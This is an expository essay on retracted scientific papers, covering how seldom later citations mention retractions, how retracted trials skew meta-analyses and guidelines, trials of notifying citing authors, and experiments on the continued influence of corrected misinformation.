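Most citations of retracted papers don't mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider found that only 5.4% of citation contexts acknowledged it, and that count is if anything generous. They searched each citing sentence for words such as "retracted", "withdrawn" and "error", searched the five sentences on either side for the first two, and looked for references to the retraction notice. They then removed false matches, such as "withdrawal symptoms", by hand. If an article mentioned the retraction once, they counted every citation of that paper in the article as an acknowledgement. They could still have missed an author who called the work "discredited" without referring to the notice.

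Zhu and colleagues found a similar rate in the microRNA literature, where 19 of 478 citing articles (4%) noted the retraction. In *Post retraction citations in context*, Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017) read 238 documents that cited retracted papers and judged the vast majority of the citations positive, even though the publisher's site displayed a clear notice. They chose retracted papers that were still drawing many citations, so their sample may exaggerate the problem.

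The pattern is very different for the best-known retracted paper in medicine, a 1998 *Lancet* paper in which Andrew Wakefield and colleagues claimed to link the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with autism. Ten of its authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010. For *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (2019), Suelzer, Deal and colleagues read 1,153 works that cited the Wakefield paper, and two people judged each one independently.

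Of the citing works published from 2005 to 2010, 38.2% mentioned the partial retraction. From 2011 to 2018, 360 of 502 (71.7%) mentioned one or both retractions, and in 2018 alone, 88.5% did. Hsiao and Schneider cite earlier studies of other notorious cases, which found that 47.5% of citations to two retracted Covid-19 papers acknowledged the retractions, as did 25.8% of citations to papers by Scott Reuben, an anaesthesiologist who fabricated trials.

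Fame therefore greatly affects whether authors mention a retraction. But 142 works published after the Wakefield paper was fully retracted still didn't mention the retraction. Few researchers in the field can have missed the news, so some of those authors presumably knew and didn't bother to say so.

### Why so few mention the retraction

Articles already in press when the notice came out can't explain much of Hsiao and Schneider's result, because the study counted only citations from the calendar year after the retraction onwards, and medical journals typically take about seven months from submission to publication. In the microRNA sample, 208 of the 478 citations came at least twelve months after the retraction. Even if all 19 acknowledgements were among those 208, about nine in ten of the late citations didn't mention the retraction.

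Unclear labels are a problem, but too small a one to explain why so many citing papers don't mention the retraction. According to research that Hsiao and Schneider review, publishers had labelled 88% of the PDFs in a sample of 150 retracted papers, while 22% and 12% of the papers in two other samples had no clear label. Tests of retraction signals show that some databases did much worse. Still, an author who opened the publisher's current copy would usually have seen a warning.

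That suggests many authors never open the current copy. Some have a PDF they downloaded before the retraction, and others have saved the reference in citation software. Suelzer and colleagues note that the software Zotero now flags retracted papers in a user's library, but that not every program does. In the migraine example, if someone saved the hospital's paper in its first month, their copy would never show the retraction.

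Authors may also copy a reference from another paper's list without opening the original. None of these studies measured how often that happens, but the way authors cite retracted papers is consistent with it. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, 79% of articles that cited a paper after its retraction mentioned it only once, compared with 70% of articles that cited it before. Most of the single mentions were in introductions and discussions, where authors often cite work for background. A passing mention does not prove that the author hadn't read the paper.

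A smaller group may not care. Mohasel Arjomandi found that papers citing retracted work had about three times the odds of later being retracted themselves, compared with other papers in the same journal and year. Paper mills probably account for some of this, since their papers often cite one another. Yet only 0.27% of the papers with one retracted reference were retracted within about three years, which leaves a great many with no known problem.

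Saved copies and copied references seem to be the best explanations for most failures to mention a retraction, but the evidence is indirect. In the RetractoBot trial, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre looked more directly at what authors knew. They emailed some authors about retracted papers those authors had cited and asked whether they knew about the retractions.

### What a citation can't show about belief

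Suelzer and colleagues judged 838 of the 1,153 works citing the Wakefield paper (72.7%) to be negative and only 94 affirmative, including 15 that had Wakefield as an author. Researchers often treat a citation as a sign of trust, which would be badly wrong for this paper. By a simple count, its influence grew after its full retraction, from 642 citations in the twelve years before to 867 in the twelve years after, according to Kühberger and colleagues.

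Software is not yet a safe substitute for reading citations to classify them. When Kühberger and colleagues looked up the same paper in Scite, a service that classifies citations automatically, it listed only eight citations as contrasting. Scite's "contrasting" category may be narrower than "negative", but that can hardly explain a difference of this size.

An author who doesn't mention a retraction doesn't necessarily believe the paper. Only 493 works in the Wakefield sample mentioned a retraction, and 272 appeared before the first, partial one. So at least 73 works published after the partial retraction criticised the paper without mentioning any retraction.

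An author who mentions a retraction has not necessarily dropped the claim. Of the 722 citation contexts that acknowledged a retraction in Hsiao and Schneider's sample, 63% presented the retracted paper as related work, and only 9% used it as an example of bad science. One article on lung cancer acknowledged that a study of a possible blood marker had been retracted, then added that further evidence for the findings had since appeared. That may be reasonable if the newer evidence is sound and doesn't depend on the retracted study.

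A fall in citations is ambiguous too. An author who learns that the migraine trial has been retracted may delete the reference but keep the sentence saying that the extract works, and cite the review instead. The trial then has one fewer citation, which a study of citation counts would record as a success for the retraction, even though the review's average still includes the trial.

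## Retracted trials inside reviews and guidelines

An average like the one in the migraine review comes from a meta-analysis, a calculation that pools the results of several trials. A systematic review gathers and assesses all the trials on a question, and it often contains several meta-analyses, one for each outcome. If a journal retracts one of the trials, marking the reference as retracted doesn't change the averages, so somebody has to redo every meta-analysis that included it.

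### How one trial moves an average

Suppose four of the nine migraine trials also recorded days off work, and the reviewers want a single figure for how many days off the extract prevents each month. A plain average would count an imprecise trial as much as a precise one, so in the simplest method, reviewers weight each trial by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have shifted the result.

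| Trial | Days saved per month | Standard error | Weight | Days × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital trial (retracted) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Second trial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Third trial | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Fourth trial | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The pooled result is 0.68 days, which is the total of the last column divided by the total weight (8.8 ÷ 13). Its standard error is 1 ÷ √13, or 0.28. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 0.13 to 1.22. Because the whole interval is above zero, the reviewers would call the result statistically significant.

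Without the hospital trial, the result is 2.8 ÷ 9, or 0.31 days, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.96. The reviewers can no longer say that the extract saves any days. The result loses its significance because the average fell. Having less data also widens the interval, but if the average had stayed at 0.68, the wider interval would still have been just above zero.

### Following 1,330 retracted trials

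Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) repeated this exercise on thousands of real meta-analyses in the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They searched two citation databases for works that cited any of 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of them. About a quarter of the trials (312) were included in a meta-analysis.

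Sixty trained student volunteers, working in two independent groups, copied out the data. The researchers then tried to reproduce each published result. They succeeded for 3,902 of 4,095 meta-analyses, and recalculated those 3,902 after excluding the retracted trials.

| Change after removing retracted trials | Meta-analyses (of 3,902) | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% |
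| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 659 | 15.7% |
| Direction of the effect changed | 392 | 8.4% |
| Both direction and significance changed | 218 | 3.9% |

The adjusted shares account for the same trial or review appearing in many meta-analyses. After this adjustment, about 79% of meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with ten trials as for those with twenty or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% versus 8.0%), perhaps because side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them.

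A change in direction doesn't always mean that the remaining trials show the opposite effect. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial, leaving no evidence. Xu and colleagues treated these as a special case of a change in both direction and significance, so the 205 could account for most of the 218 cases where both changed.

The 16% figure also needs care because, as a women's health researcher who has flagged about 1,000 suspect papers pointed out in The BMJ's *Rapid responses* (2025), removing any trials, good or bad, would make some results lose significance. The researcher was more worried by the changes in direction and size. Xu and colleagues did not test how much of the 16% comes from having less data, which they could have done by removing sound trials at random for comparison.

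An earlier study by Fanelli and colleagues had a much more reassuring result, but by a lenient test. According to the summary in Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine the impact of a study/studies*, 96% of recalculated results stayed within the original confidence interval. The days-off-work example passes this test because the recalculated effect, 0.31, lies within the original interval of 0.13 to 1.22, even though the effect more than halved and lost its significance.

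Many reviewers could have avoided the problem. Xu and colleagues found that 324 of the 847 reviews (38%) came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they pooled. The rest were published before the retractions. *Retracted publications in pharmacy systematic reviews* similarly found that retracted papers cited in systematic reviews had taken significantly longer to be retracted than those that weren't.

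### From reviews to guidelines

Xu and colleagues next searched for clinical guidelines that had used the most distorted reviews. The 218 double changes came from 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from those reviews. That is about 2.3 guidelines per review, although the researchers report at least three. This ratio applies only to the worst-affected reviews.

A guideline can cite a distorted review without relying on the distorted result. One review of drugs for nausea after surgery compared droperidol with granisetron using 19 trials, 16 of which were later retracted. Across all 19, patients on droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea, but the three trials that weren't retracted showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline cited the review but didn't use that comparison.

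In another case, a 2019 guideline advised against giving aromatase inhibitors alone for unexplained infertility, citing a review of one such drug, letrozole. Removing one retracted trial from a meta-analysis of four trials changed letrozole's effect from 0.40 fewer mature follicles than the standard drug to 0.20 more. It is less clear whether the advice should change, because the affected result counts follicles rather than births. The 157 documents are therefore guidelines that might need checking, and nobody has shown how many gave wrong advice.

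### Did anyone go back and check?

*An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers from retracted research* (Avenell, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) followed 12 trials by one Japanese research group. The trials reported that vitamins and bone drugs prevented hip fractures in older people, many of them with Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease or a previous stroke. Journals retracted all 12 between June 2016 and April 2019.

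By August 2016, 68 reviews, guidelines and later trials had cited the 12 trials. The researchers repeated the reviewers' calculations where they could and otherwise used their own judgement. They concluded that without the 12 trials, the findings of 13 reviews and guidelines would probably change, those of 11 probably wouldn't, and eight were unclear. In November 2018 they looked for any published correction or reassessment of the 68 works and found one.

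One in 68 understates the response, because the other 36 works were later trials, or reviews that had left the data out, and so had no average to recalculate. One in 13 is a fairer figure, though still a poor one. Journals had retracted ten of the 12 trials more than a year before the check, so lack of time doesn't explain much of the poor response. Some authors may have checked their work privately and found no problem, which Avenell and colleagues would have missed because they looked only for published notices and didn't contact anyone. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites other research in which authors corrected only 5% of systematic reviews after a retraction. Avenell and colleagues later tested in a randomised trial whether writing to authors would help.

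The one corrected work was a 2006 review of vitamin K by Cockayne and colleagues. It reported that the odds of hip fracture were 77% lower with the vitamin (odds ratio 0.23, confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47). Three of the trials behind that figure were among the 12. Without them, the odds ratio was 0.30, still a large reduction, but the confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 1.74, so the remaining trials were compatible with anything from a very large benefit to substantial harm.

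Cockayne's team had published this second calculation in the original review, ten years before the retractions, because the three trials came from a single centre and their patients had an unusually high risk of fracture. Japan's 2011 osteoporosis guidelines left out this caveat. They cited the review as their only evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures, so they cited the trials only indirectly.

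The trials also affected new research. Avenell and colleagues identified eight later trials whose authors had used the retracted results to help justify their own. One gave 2,919 people B vitamins or a placebo for two years, partly to resolve a conflict between a retracted trial and two others. It found no effect on fractures.

### How reviews turn a claim into common knowledge

A claim can look better supported than it is once several reviews repeat it. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) mapped this process for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations between them.

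Only ten of the papers relevant to the dispute had tested whether the protein or its precursors were abnormally present in patients' muscle. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim and received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. Two of those six came from the same laboratory, so avoidance of a rival group can't fully explain why other researchers rarely cited them.

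Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If 30 papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they create 120 two-step paths without adding any data. Greenberg calls it amplification when a claim gains support through citations to papers that contain no evidence about it. In the myositis network, 63% of all paths ran through one review, and 95% ran through at least one of four reviews by the same research group, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random.

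Citations could also change the meaning of a result. One team found neither the precursor protein nor β-amyloid in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing them in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the claim. Within ten years, those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

These numbers make the growth in belief look larger than it was, because paths multiply much faster than papers do. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold. Greenberg also chose a single claim and classified most of the text alone, although a colleague checked 17% of it. The study doesn't concern a retraction, since the evidence against the claim was in print all along.

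In the tree of 155 papers, the same number of papers cited each intermediate paper. In Greenberg's network, a few reviews connected most of the later papers to the evidence, which suggests that correcting those reviews would do the most good. It would reach far more readers than correcting four typical papers, but it would not change the later papers.

### Does the harm grow with distance?

Huang and colleagues argue that retracted papers do more harm to works that cite them indirectly than to works that cite them directly. They define harm as the percentage by which a paper's citations fall below the average for papers from the same journal and field published within a year of it. In the fourth year after publication, the median harm was 19% for papers that cited retracted work directly, 27% for papers two citation steps away, and 47% for papers six steps away.

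The measure would find harm almost anywhere, because a few papers attract a great many citations and pull the average far above what a typical paper receives. If nine papers have five citations each and a tenth has 55, the average is ten. The measure would then count 50% harm for nine of the ten papers, even if none of them had any connection to a retraction. The study has no control group of unconnected papers, so it can't establish how much harm the formula would find among them.

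Citation counts also vary widely. In year four, a quarter of the papers that directly cited a retracted paper had at least 63% more citations than the average for comparable papers. Skewed counts alone don't explain why the median rises with distance from the retracted paper, but a control group would be needed to tell whether retracted papers cause the rise.

Better evidence about indirect spread comes from reading individual papers, and it is mixed. The vitamin K guideline clearly relied on retracted trials through a review, as did about one in seven of the second-generation papers in the case Hsiao and Schneider describe. But according to Avenell and colleagues, van der Vet and Nijveen studied one preclinical paper and concluded that indirect citations had not spread the problem. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common indirect spread is.

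### Cochrane's search of its own reviews

Cochrane has begun checking its reviews systematically for retracted studies. Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them in Cochrane reviews* (2026) describes how Cochrane uses the Retraction Watch Database to tag retracted studies in CENTRAL, its database of trial reports, and then matches them to the reviews that include their results. Cochrane ignores retracted papers that reviewers mention only as background. Just under 1% of its 9,500 reviews, or fewer than 95, had a retracted study in their analyses.

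Cochrane's staff first add a note warning readers that an assessment is under way. The review's authors then check how much of the data came from retracted studies, recalculate the results without them, and reassess how certain the evidence is. An editor decides whether a note is enough or whether Cochrane should retract the review.

There is no fixed threshold for retracting a review because it includes data from a retracted study. Cochrane reports that some people it consulted would retract a review if 15% of its data came from such a study, some would require more than 50%, and others thought this alone would rarely justify retraction.

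Two test cases were reassuring. A review of antioxidants for female infertility included seven retracted trials, four of which contributed to its main result on pregnancy. Removing those four from an analysis of 37 studies lowered the odds ratio from 1.65 to 1.47, and the confidence interval still indicated a benefit. The retracted trials had partly offset one another, since removing only the largest would have raised the odds ratio to 1.89, while removing a different one would have lowered it to 1.52. For two outcomes in a comparison between antioxidants, the only usable data came from a retracted trial, so the review now has no evidence on them. The overall findings of the second review, on fertility drugs for polycystic ovary syndrome, were also judged to hold.

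The process used to be slow. An automated tool flagged four retracted papers in the antioxidant review in December 2023, but Cochrane didn't add a note until a year later. Even now, authors can't just delete a retracted trial and republish. Cochrane requires a full update with a new search, because readers take a new publication date to mean that the review is current. Until the update is done, the review carries a warning, but its average still includes the trial. Cochrane's procedure also has no step for notifying the writers of guidelines that used the review.

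### What forward tracing misses

A search that starts from retractions misses unreliable trials that journals haven't retracted. In a reply to the VITALITY study, the team that had raised concerns about the 172 Asemi trials gave figures for the 157 it found in one citation database. Journals had retracted 22, which reviews, guidelines and consensus statements had cited 289 times. The other 135 had 1,989 such citations. If the team's concerns about all the trials are right, tracing from the retractions would have found about 13% of the affected citations. Another reply in The BMJ, citing several recent estimates, put the share of randomised trials too untrustworthy to use in reviews at 25–40%, and if that is roughly right, retracted trials are a small part of the problem.

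Searches also miss many works that rely on retracted trials. Xu and colleagues covered only English-language guidelines, and they didn't track trials that guideline writers had cited directly. They also left out network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once, because few published enough data to recalculate their results. Avenell and colleagues found five relevant publications, including large US government reviews, that the two main citation databases didn't list.

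Neither team could measure what happened to patients. Avenell and colleagues found no trials in which other groups tested bisphosphonates, a common type of bone drug, in the kinds of patients the Japanese group had studied. They suspect that the apparently convincing results discouraged other researchers from running such trials, an effect that a citation search would miss.

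## Randomised trials of telling authors they cited a retracted paper

Authors may leave retracted trials in their reviews because they never heard about the retractions, or because they heard and did nothing. Two teams have run randomised trials of emailing authors about retractions. One team counted later citations of the retracted papers, and the other looked for corrections to published reviews and guidelines.

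### The RetractoBot trial

RetractoBot is a program that emails researchers when a journal retracts a paper they have cited. Its makers at the University of Oxford knew of no other service that did this, according to the Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot*. Other tools check references during writing or submission, which doesn't help with papers already in print.

*Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, describes the trial. The team took 15,921 retracted articles published since 2000 from PubMed and randomised the articles instead of people. For 7,958 of them, the program emailed citing authors whose addresses were public. It sent no emails about the other 7,963. Elsevier, which partly funded the project, gave the team access to its citation database, Scopus.

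In January and February 2024, the program sent 246,749 deliverable emails, about 31 for every article in the emailed group. The researchers then waited three months for papers already in press to come out, and counted new citations from May 2024 to May 2025.

The emails made no significant difference to the citation rate. The estimated effect was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). The trial used a type of model that normally gives results on a logarithmic scale. Read that way, the estimate is a fall of 0.7%, and the interval runs from a fall of 5.4% to a rise of 4.2%. If the numbers are instead citations per article, the largest fall in the interval is one citation a year for every 18 articles. On either reading, the emails prevented few citations, if any.

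### Most authors who answered hadn't known

The emails also included a question about whether authors already knew of the retractions. Of the 15,667 who answered, 12,631 (80.6%) said they had not known about any of them, so the emails did not fail simply because everyone already knew.

About one in 16 emails got a reply, and people who already knew of the retraction may have been less likely to answer, so the true share who didn't know could be well below 80%. The figure also combines authors who cited an article before its retraction with those who cited it afterwards. Still, it fits the suspicion that ignorance is a large part of why only about one in twenty later citations mentions the retraction.

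Authors mostly didn't mind being told. DeVito and colleagues received 482 substantive comments and judged 57.7% of them positive. But some authors felt the emails cast unnecessary doubt on their research, according to Academica's *Researchers build tools to identify the research papers built on retracted studies*.

### Who writes the later citations?

The program emailed people who had already cited an article, but the researchers counted new citations by anyone. If most new citations came from people who had never cited the article before, the emails could have stopped nearly every recipient from citing it again and barely changed the total. The trial therefore doesn't show that authors read the emails and went on citing the articles anyway.

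How much the emails could have changed recipients' behaviour depends on how many of the new citations the recipients would have made without the emails. The table uses the 5.4% fall at the edge of the confidence interval.

| Share of new citations due from emailed authors | Largest fall among those authors that fits the result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 11% |

The emails did very little if their recipients would otherwise have written half of the new citations. But if the recipients would have written only one in twenty, they could all have stopped citing the articles without the trial detecting it.

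Nobody has published the actual share of later citations that come from newcomers, but two studies suggest there are many. In *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, Woo and Walsh examined 103,245 citations of 2,123 retracted articles and used a language-processing model to measure how far apart the subjects of the citing and cited articles were. Citations made after a retraction were more likely to come from distant fields, and this link was much stronger when the retracted article had appeared in a high-status journal. Woo and Walsh think that some authors working outside their own field trust the journal's name and cite the article without reading it closely, or perhaps at all.

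Dinh, Sarol and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic Examination of Pre- and Post-Retraction Citations*, studied 4,871 retracted articles and found that most later citations came from other countries. This is weaker evidence because a typical article may get most of its citations from abroad anyway. In a subset whose citation contexts they examined, the later citations also came from other disciplines.

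Neither study settles the question, because an author from a distant field may have cited the article before. DeVito and colleagues could get closer to an answer by comparing the two groups again, counting only new citations by people who had cited the same article before the trial.

### Other reasons the effect could be small

The emails came too late for many articles. RetractoBot is meant to email authors when an article they cited is retracted, but the trial covered articles published as far back as 2000, and journals had retracted some of them long before 2024. Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, matched the Retraction Watch Database with an open index of citations and found that half of all citations made after a retraction came within 614 days of it. For an article retracted in 2015, most citations that an email might have prevented would have been in print before the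 trial began.

There are also few citations to prevent for any one article. Among papers cited at least once after retraction, Thornhill found a median of three such citations over their whole history. The trial made up for this by including thousands of articles, but a busy author might reasonably wonder how often the warning would be useful.

The three-month wait was probably too short as well. Papers usually take seven months from submission to publication, so many that came out before September 2024, roughly the first third of the follow-up year, would already have been with a journal when the emails arrived. Authors can still remove a reference during revision, but fewer will do so than if they had known while writing.

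Randomising by article creates another problem, because one author may have cited articles in both groups. An author emailed about an article in one group might have checked their other references and dropped an article in the other, which would make the groups look more alike. DeVito and colleagues suggest that retraction warnings in citation software may already be having an effect. If so, the warnings would have prevented some citations in both groups, leaving fewer for the emails to prevent.

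The trial is therefore good evidence that a single round of emails to past citers, often years after the retraction, does little to reduce total citations within about a year, but it is poor evidence about how an individual author responds to the news. *RetractoBot* (Wartolowska, Irving and colleagues, 2019), the team's original protocol, included a second year of follow-up. That year would have ended in May 2026, but the team does not appear to have published the results. A longer follow-up would address the problem of papers that were already in press, but not that of authors citing a retracted paper for the first time.

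### Asking for a repair

RetractoBot's makers wanted authors to avoid citing a retracted paper in future. Correcting a review is a bigger request, because its authors have to return to work they finished years ago. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested how authors respond to this request in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*.

They started with 27 retracted trials by the Japanese group whose work on hip fractures Avenell had traced before, and found 88 systematic reviews and guidelines that had used at least one as evidence without acknowledging the retraction. By August 2021, these 88 documents had received more than 10,900 citations, and other guidelines and position statements had cited them 213 times.

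Two researchers independently judged whether each document's findings would change without the retracted trials. They concluded that the findings of 45 documents (51%) probably would. In 39 of the 45, they expected a substantial change, meaning that a finding would change direction, for example from a benefit to no effect. They agreed in 85% of cases on whether the findings would change, but they didn't recalculate the results.

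In the VITALITY study, by comparison, removing retracted trials changed the statistical significance of only 16% of meta-analyses. The two studies used different measures, and the evidence they examined also differed. The Japanese group often published several trials on the same question in patients whom few others had studied, so a review that lost one of the group's trials often lost others too and had little other evidence left.

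The reviewers hadn't caught the problem in their quality checks. In 42 of the 88 documents, the authors had graded the retracted trials, mostly as moderate or high quality, and none of the 88 recorded any doubt about the trials' integrity. Reviewers use such checks to find weaknesses in a trial's design, and a fabricated trial can have an excellent design on paper.

Two of the documents changed before the team could send any emails, which left 86. For each document, the team randomised whether to copy in the journal's editor and, if there was more than one author, whether to write to the contact author alone or to as many as three authors. They sent up to three monthly emails in autumn 2020. Each email listed the retracted trials and included a copy of the document with those trials highlighted. The team asked whether the authors thought any action was necessary, but didn't give their own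 view of the damage.

Replies arrived for 44 of the 86 documents (51%). Writing to three authors drew a reply in 62% of cases, compared with 40% when writing to one. Copying in the editor made no significant difference (52% with the editor, 48% without). The organisations and authors who wrote guidelines were no more responsive than the others, and half never replied.

### Nine corrections

A year after the emails, only nine of the 86 documents (10%) had a published correction. Five were letters to the journal, three were notices and one was a retraction of a review. For five of the nine, the journal hadn't linked the notice or letter to the original document, so a reader who opened the review or guideline would have seen no warning.

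Notifying extra authors didn't increase the number of corrections, and neither did notifying editors. Authors acted on five of the 44 documents whose findings would probably change and on four of the other 42, so they didn't seem to put the worst cases first. With so few corrections, though, the team could easily have missed a real difference.

Every group in this trial received emails, so we can't tell how many of the nine corrections would have happened anyway. There is some reason to think the emails helped, because no author or editor who replied mentioned an existing plan to publish a correction. In a separate study of 98 retracted trials, Kataoka and colleagues looked at 148 reviews and guidelines that had included one of the trials before its retraction. Eight had been corrected, three of them because of emails from Avenell's team. Without those three, the correction rate was about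 3%, compared with 10% in this trial. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different documents, but it suggests that emails can raise the correction rate severalfold and still leave about nine in ten documents uncorrected.

The 0.125 chance used for the tree of 155 papers also came from these emails. That figure evidently includes the two documents that changed before the emails, and without them it falls to 0.105.

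### Why authors did nothing

For 35 of the 44 documents with a reply, the authors planned no action or left their plans unclear. The researchers sorted the explanations they received.

| What the authors or editors wrote | Documents |
|---|---|
| The retracted trials had little or no effect on the findings | 12 |
| The document was too old to be worth reassessing | 5 |
| The retractions came after publication | 3 |
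| They lacked the resources to redo the analysis | 3 |
| They would remove the trials in a future update | 2 |

Some of these are good reasons. If a review's conclusion is the same without the retracted trial, its authors may see nothing to correct, although readers can't know the conclusion is unchanged unless somebody tells them. But the team had expected a substantial change in three of the 12 documents in the first row, and all three groups of authors disagreed without explaining why. Other researchers were still citing four of the five "too old" documents in 2021. In two of the three cases where the authors blamed the timing, some of the retractions had come months before they submitted the work or before it appeared online.

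Four contact authors already knew they had relied on retracted work but hadn't told their readers. The team expected the findings of one guideline, which had more than 1,500 citations, to change substantially, but its contact author asked to be taken off the mailing list.

A plausible explanation is that repairing old work takes time and brings the author little benefit. An author gets a publication for a new review, but recalculating an old one mainly draws attention to someone else's mistake. The replies about resources and old documents support this only indirectly, since the team lists no reasons related to credit or careers.

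Some authors didn't know what was expected of them. Four asked the researchers for advice, but the researchers could only answer that no official guidance existed and that the authors might consider publishing a notice. Cochrane has since written a step-by-step procedure for its own reviews. One editor didn't think the problem was his responsibility. Two of the documents had appeared in journals that had themselves retracted one of the Japanese trials, and neither journal had corrected them.

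Avenell and colleagues concluded that publishers shouldn't wait for authors to respond before putting a visible mark on any review or guideline that relies on retracted work. The mark should stay until the authors explain whether the findings still hold. Cochrane already puts such warnings on its reviews, and bots do something similar on Wikipedia. A publisher can add the mark without recalculating anything.

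## Laboratory experiments on belief after a correction

A warning on a review helps only if its readers stop relying on the claim. In laboratory experiments, where everyone reads the correction, many people who remember it still use the withdrawn information in their reasoning. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

In 1975 Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people feedback on how well they had done at a task, then told them it was false. People still rated their true ability in line with the feedback, as Johnson and Seifert (1994) recount in *Suppression of Misinformation in Memory*. Harman drew on experiments like this one to argue that people don't keep track of their reasons for their beliefs.

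One explanation for why beliefs survive a correction is that people draw further conclusions before it arrives and never undo them. Someone who hears that they are good at judging character may decide to trust their first impressions, and keep doing so after learning that the praise was made up. If this were the only reason, an immediate correction would work.

### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, studied belief after a correction using a story about a warehouse fire, adapted from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. They gave 64 students at the University of Michigan a booklet of 13 short messages about the investigation, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. The fifth message said that a closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A later message from the police investigator said that the closet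 had been empty before the fire.

One group read this correction on the next page, and another read it as the twelfth message. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and then filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions covered facts from the messages, and ten more, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay, required some inference. A scorer who didn't know which group each student was in counted the answers that fitted a fire caused by carelessly stored paint and gas.

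| What the students read | Answers that fitted careless storage | Mentions of the paint or gas as if they were there |
|---|---|---|
| The closet was empty all along | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Paint and gas, corrected on the next page | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Paint and gas, corrected near the end | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Both corrected groups blamed careless storage about three times as often as the control group, and the timing of the correction made no significant difference. Every student in the late group remembered the correction, as did 91% of those who read it immediately. Excluding the few who forgot it didn't change the pattern.

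The students who read the immediate correction had almost no time to draw conclusions from the paint and gas before learning that neither was there. The correction also came before they read about the explosions and other features of the fire that paint and gas could explain. So they probably used the false cause to explain the fire when they already had the correction in memory.

### Supplying another cause

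A correction alone leaves the explosions in the story unexplained. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) tried supplying another explanation. They gave 81 students a slightly longer version of the story. After the correction, one group also read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances, which pointed to arson.

| What the students read | Answers that fitted careless storage |
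|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then a bare correction | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 |
| Signs of arson, with no mention of paint or gas | 2.10 |

Students who never read about the paint and gas still gave 2.10 such answers, so the false message added 2.22. The bare correction removed about 8% of that increase. The correction with another cause removed about 77%, even though fewer students who received it remembered it (75%, compared with 95% for the bare one). This suggests that learning a new cause reduced such answers more than remembering that the old one was wrong.

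The improvement was less complete than it appears from those scores. Students who read about the arson still mentioned the paint and gas themselves 3.25 times on average, almost as often as students who read no correction (3.47).

In another experiment in the same paper, some students read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Four in five remembered this, but the group averaged 1.13 answers that fitted careless storage, compared with 3.40 for students who read about the closet and then the correction. A false statement therefore has to help explain something to influence people, and remembering it isn't enough.

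Asking people directly what they believe would have missed most of this. Only 13% of the students in that experiment named the paint and gas when asked what was responsible for the fire, and some of those who didn't had never seen a correction. Students brought up the false cause when they had to explain the fumes or the explosions.

According to a review of the research in Connor Desai's doctoral thesis, *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2018), another cause has to account for the same facts as the old one, and it has to come from the story, because a cause that readers invent themselves doesn't help. Giving another cause also works in stories other than the warehouse one. Nyhan and Reifler (2015) gave people a story hinting that a senator had resigned over embezzlement and tax fraud. Readers were less likely to believe the hint if the correction gave another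 reason for the resignation than if it only denied the hint.

A journal can sometimes do the same. In the migraine example, it could explain that a spreadsheet swapped the labels of a dozen patients, producing the 40% difference between the groups. If it said only that the results are unreliable, that difference would remain unexplained.

### Why a remembered correction fails

Psychologists have two main explanations for the continued influence effect. The first is that readers build a mental model of how an event came about. Removing the paint and gas leaves a gap in that model, and people prefer a complete model with an error to an accurate one with a gap. The arson experiment and the shop across the street both fit this explanation well.

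The other explanation is a failure of retrieval. The false statement and its correction both stay in memory, but the false statement comes to mind more easily because recognising something familiar is quick, while remembering its correction takes effort.

Johnson and Seifert looked for this kind of interference in their 1994 paper. They had 133 students read short news-style stories on a computer. In one story, an athlete was going to join a team in Boston, and then his agent announced that he had signed for Dallas. A later sentence mentioned his new team, and then a word appeared on the screen and the students had to say whether it had been in the story. When the word was "Dallas" and it appeared 300 milliseconds after the sentence, students who read this version recognised it more slowly than students whose version mentioned Boston only in passing. When it appeared after 850 milliseconds,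 the difference had gone.

This suggests that an outdated fact can briefly interfere with the right one. But the slowdown was statistically significant only across students, not across stories, so a few of the stories may have produced it. It also lasted less than a second, and students answering a questionnaire have much longer to think.

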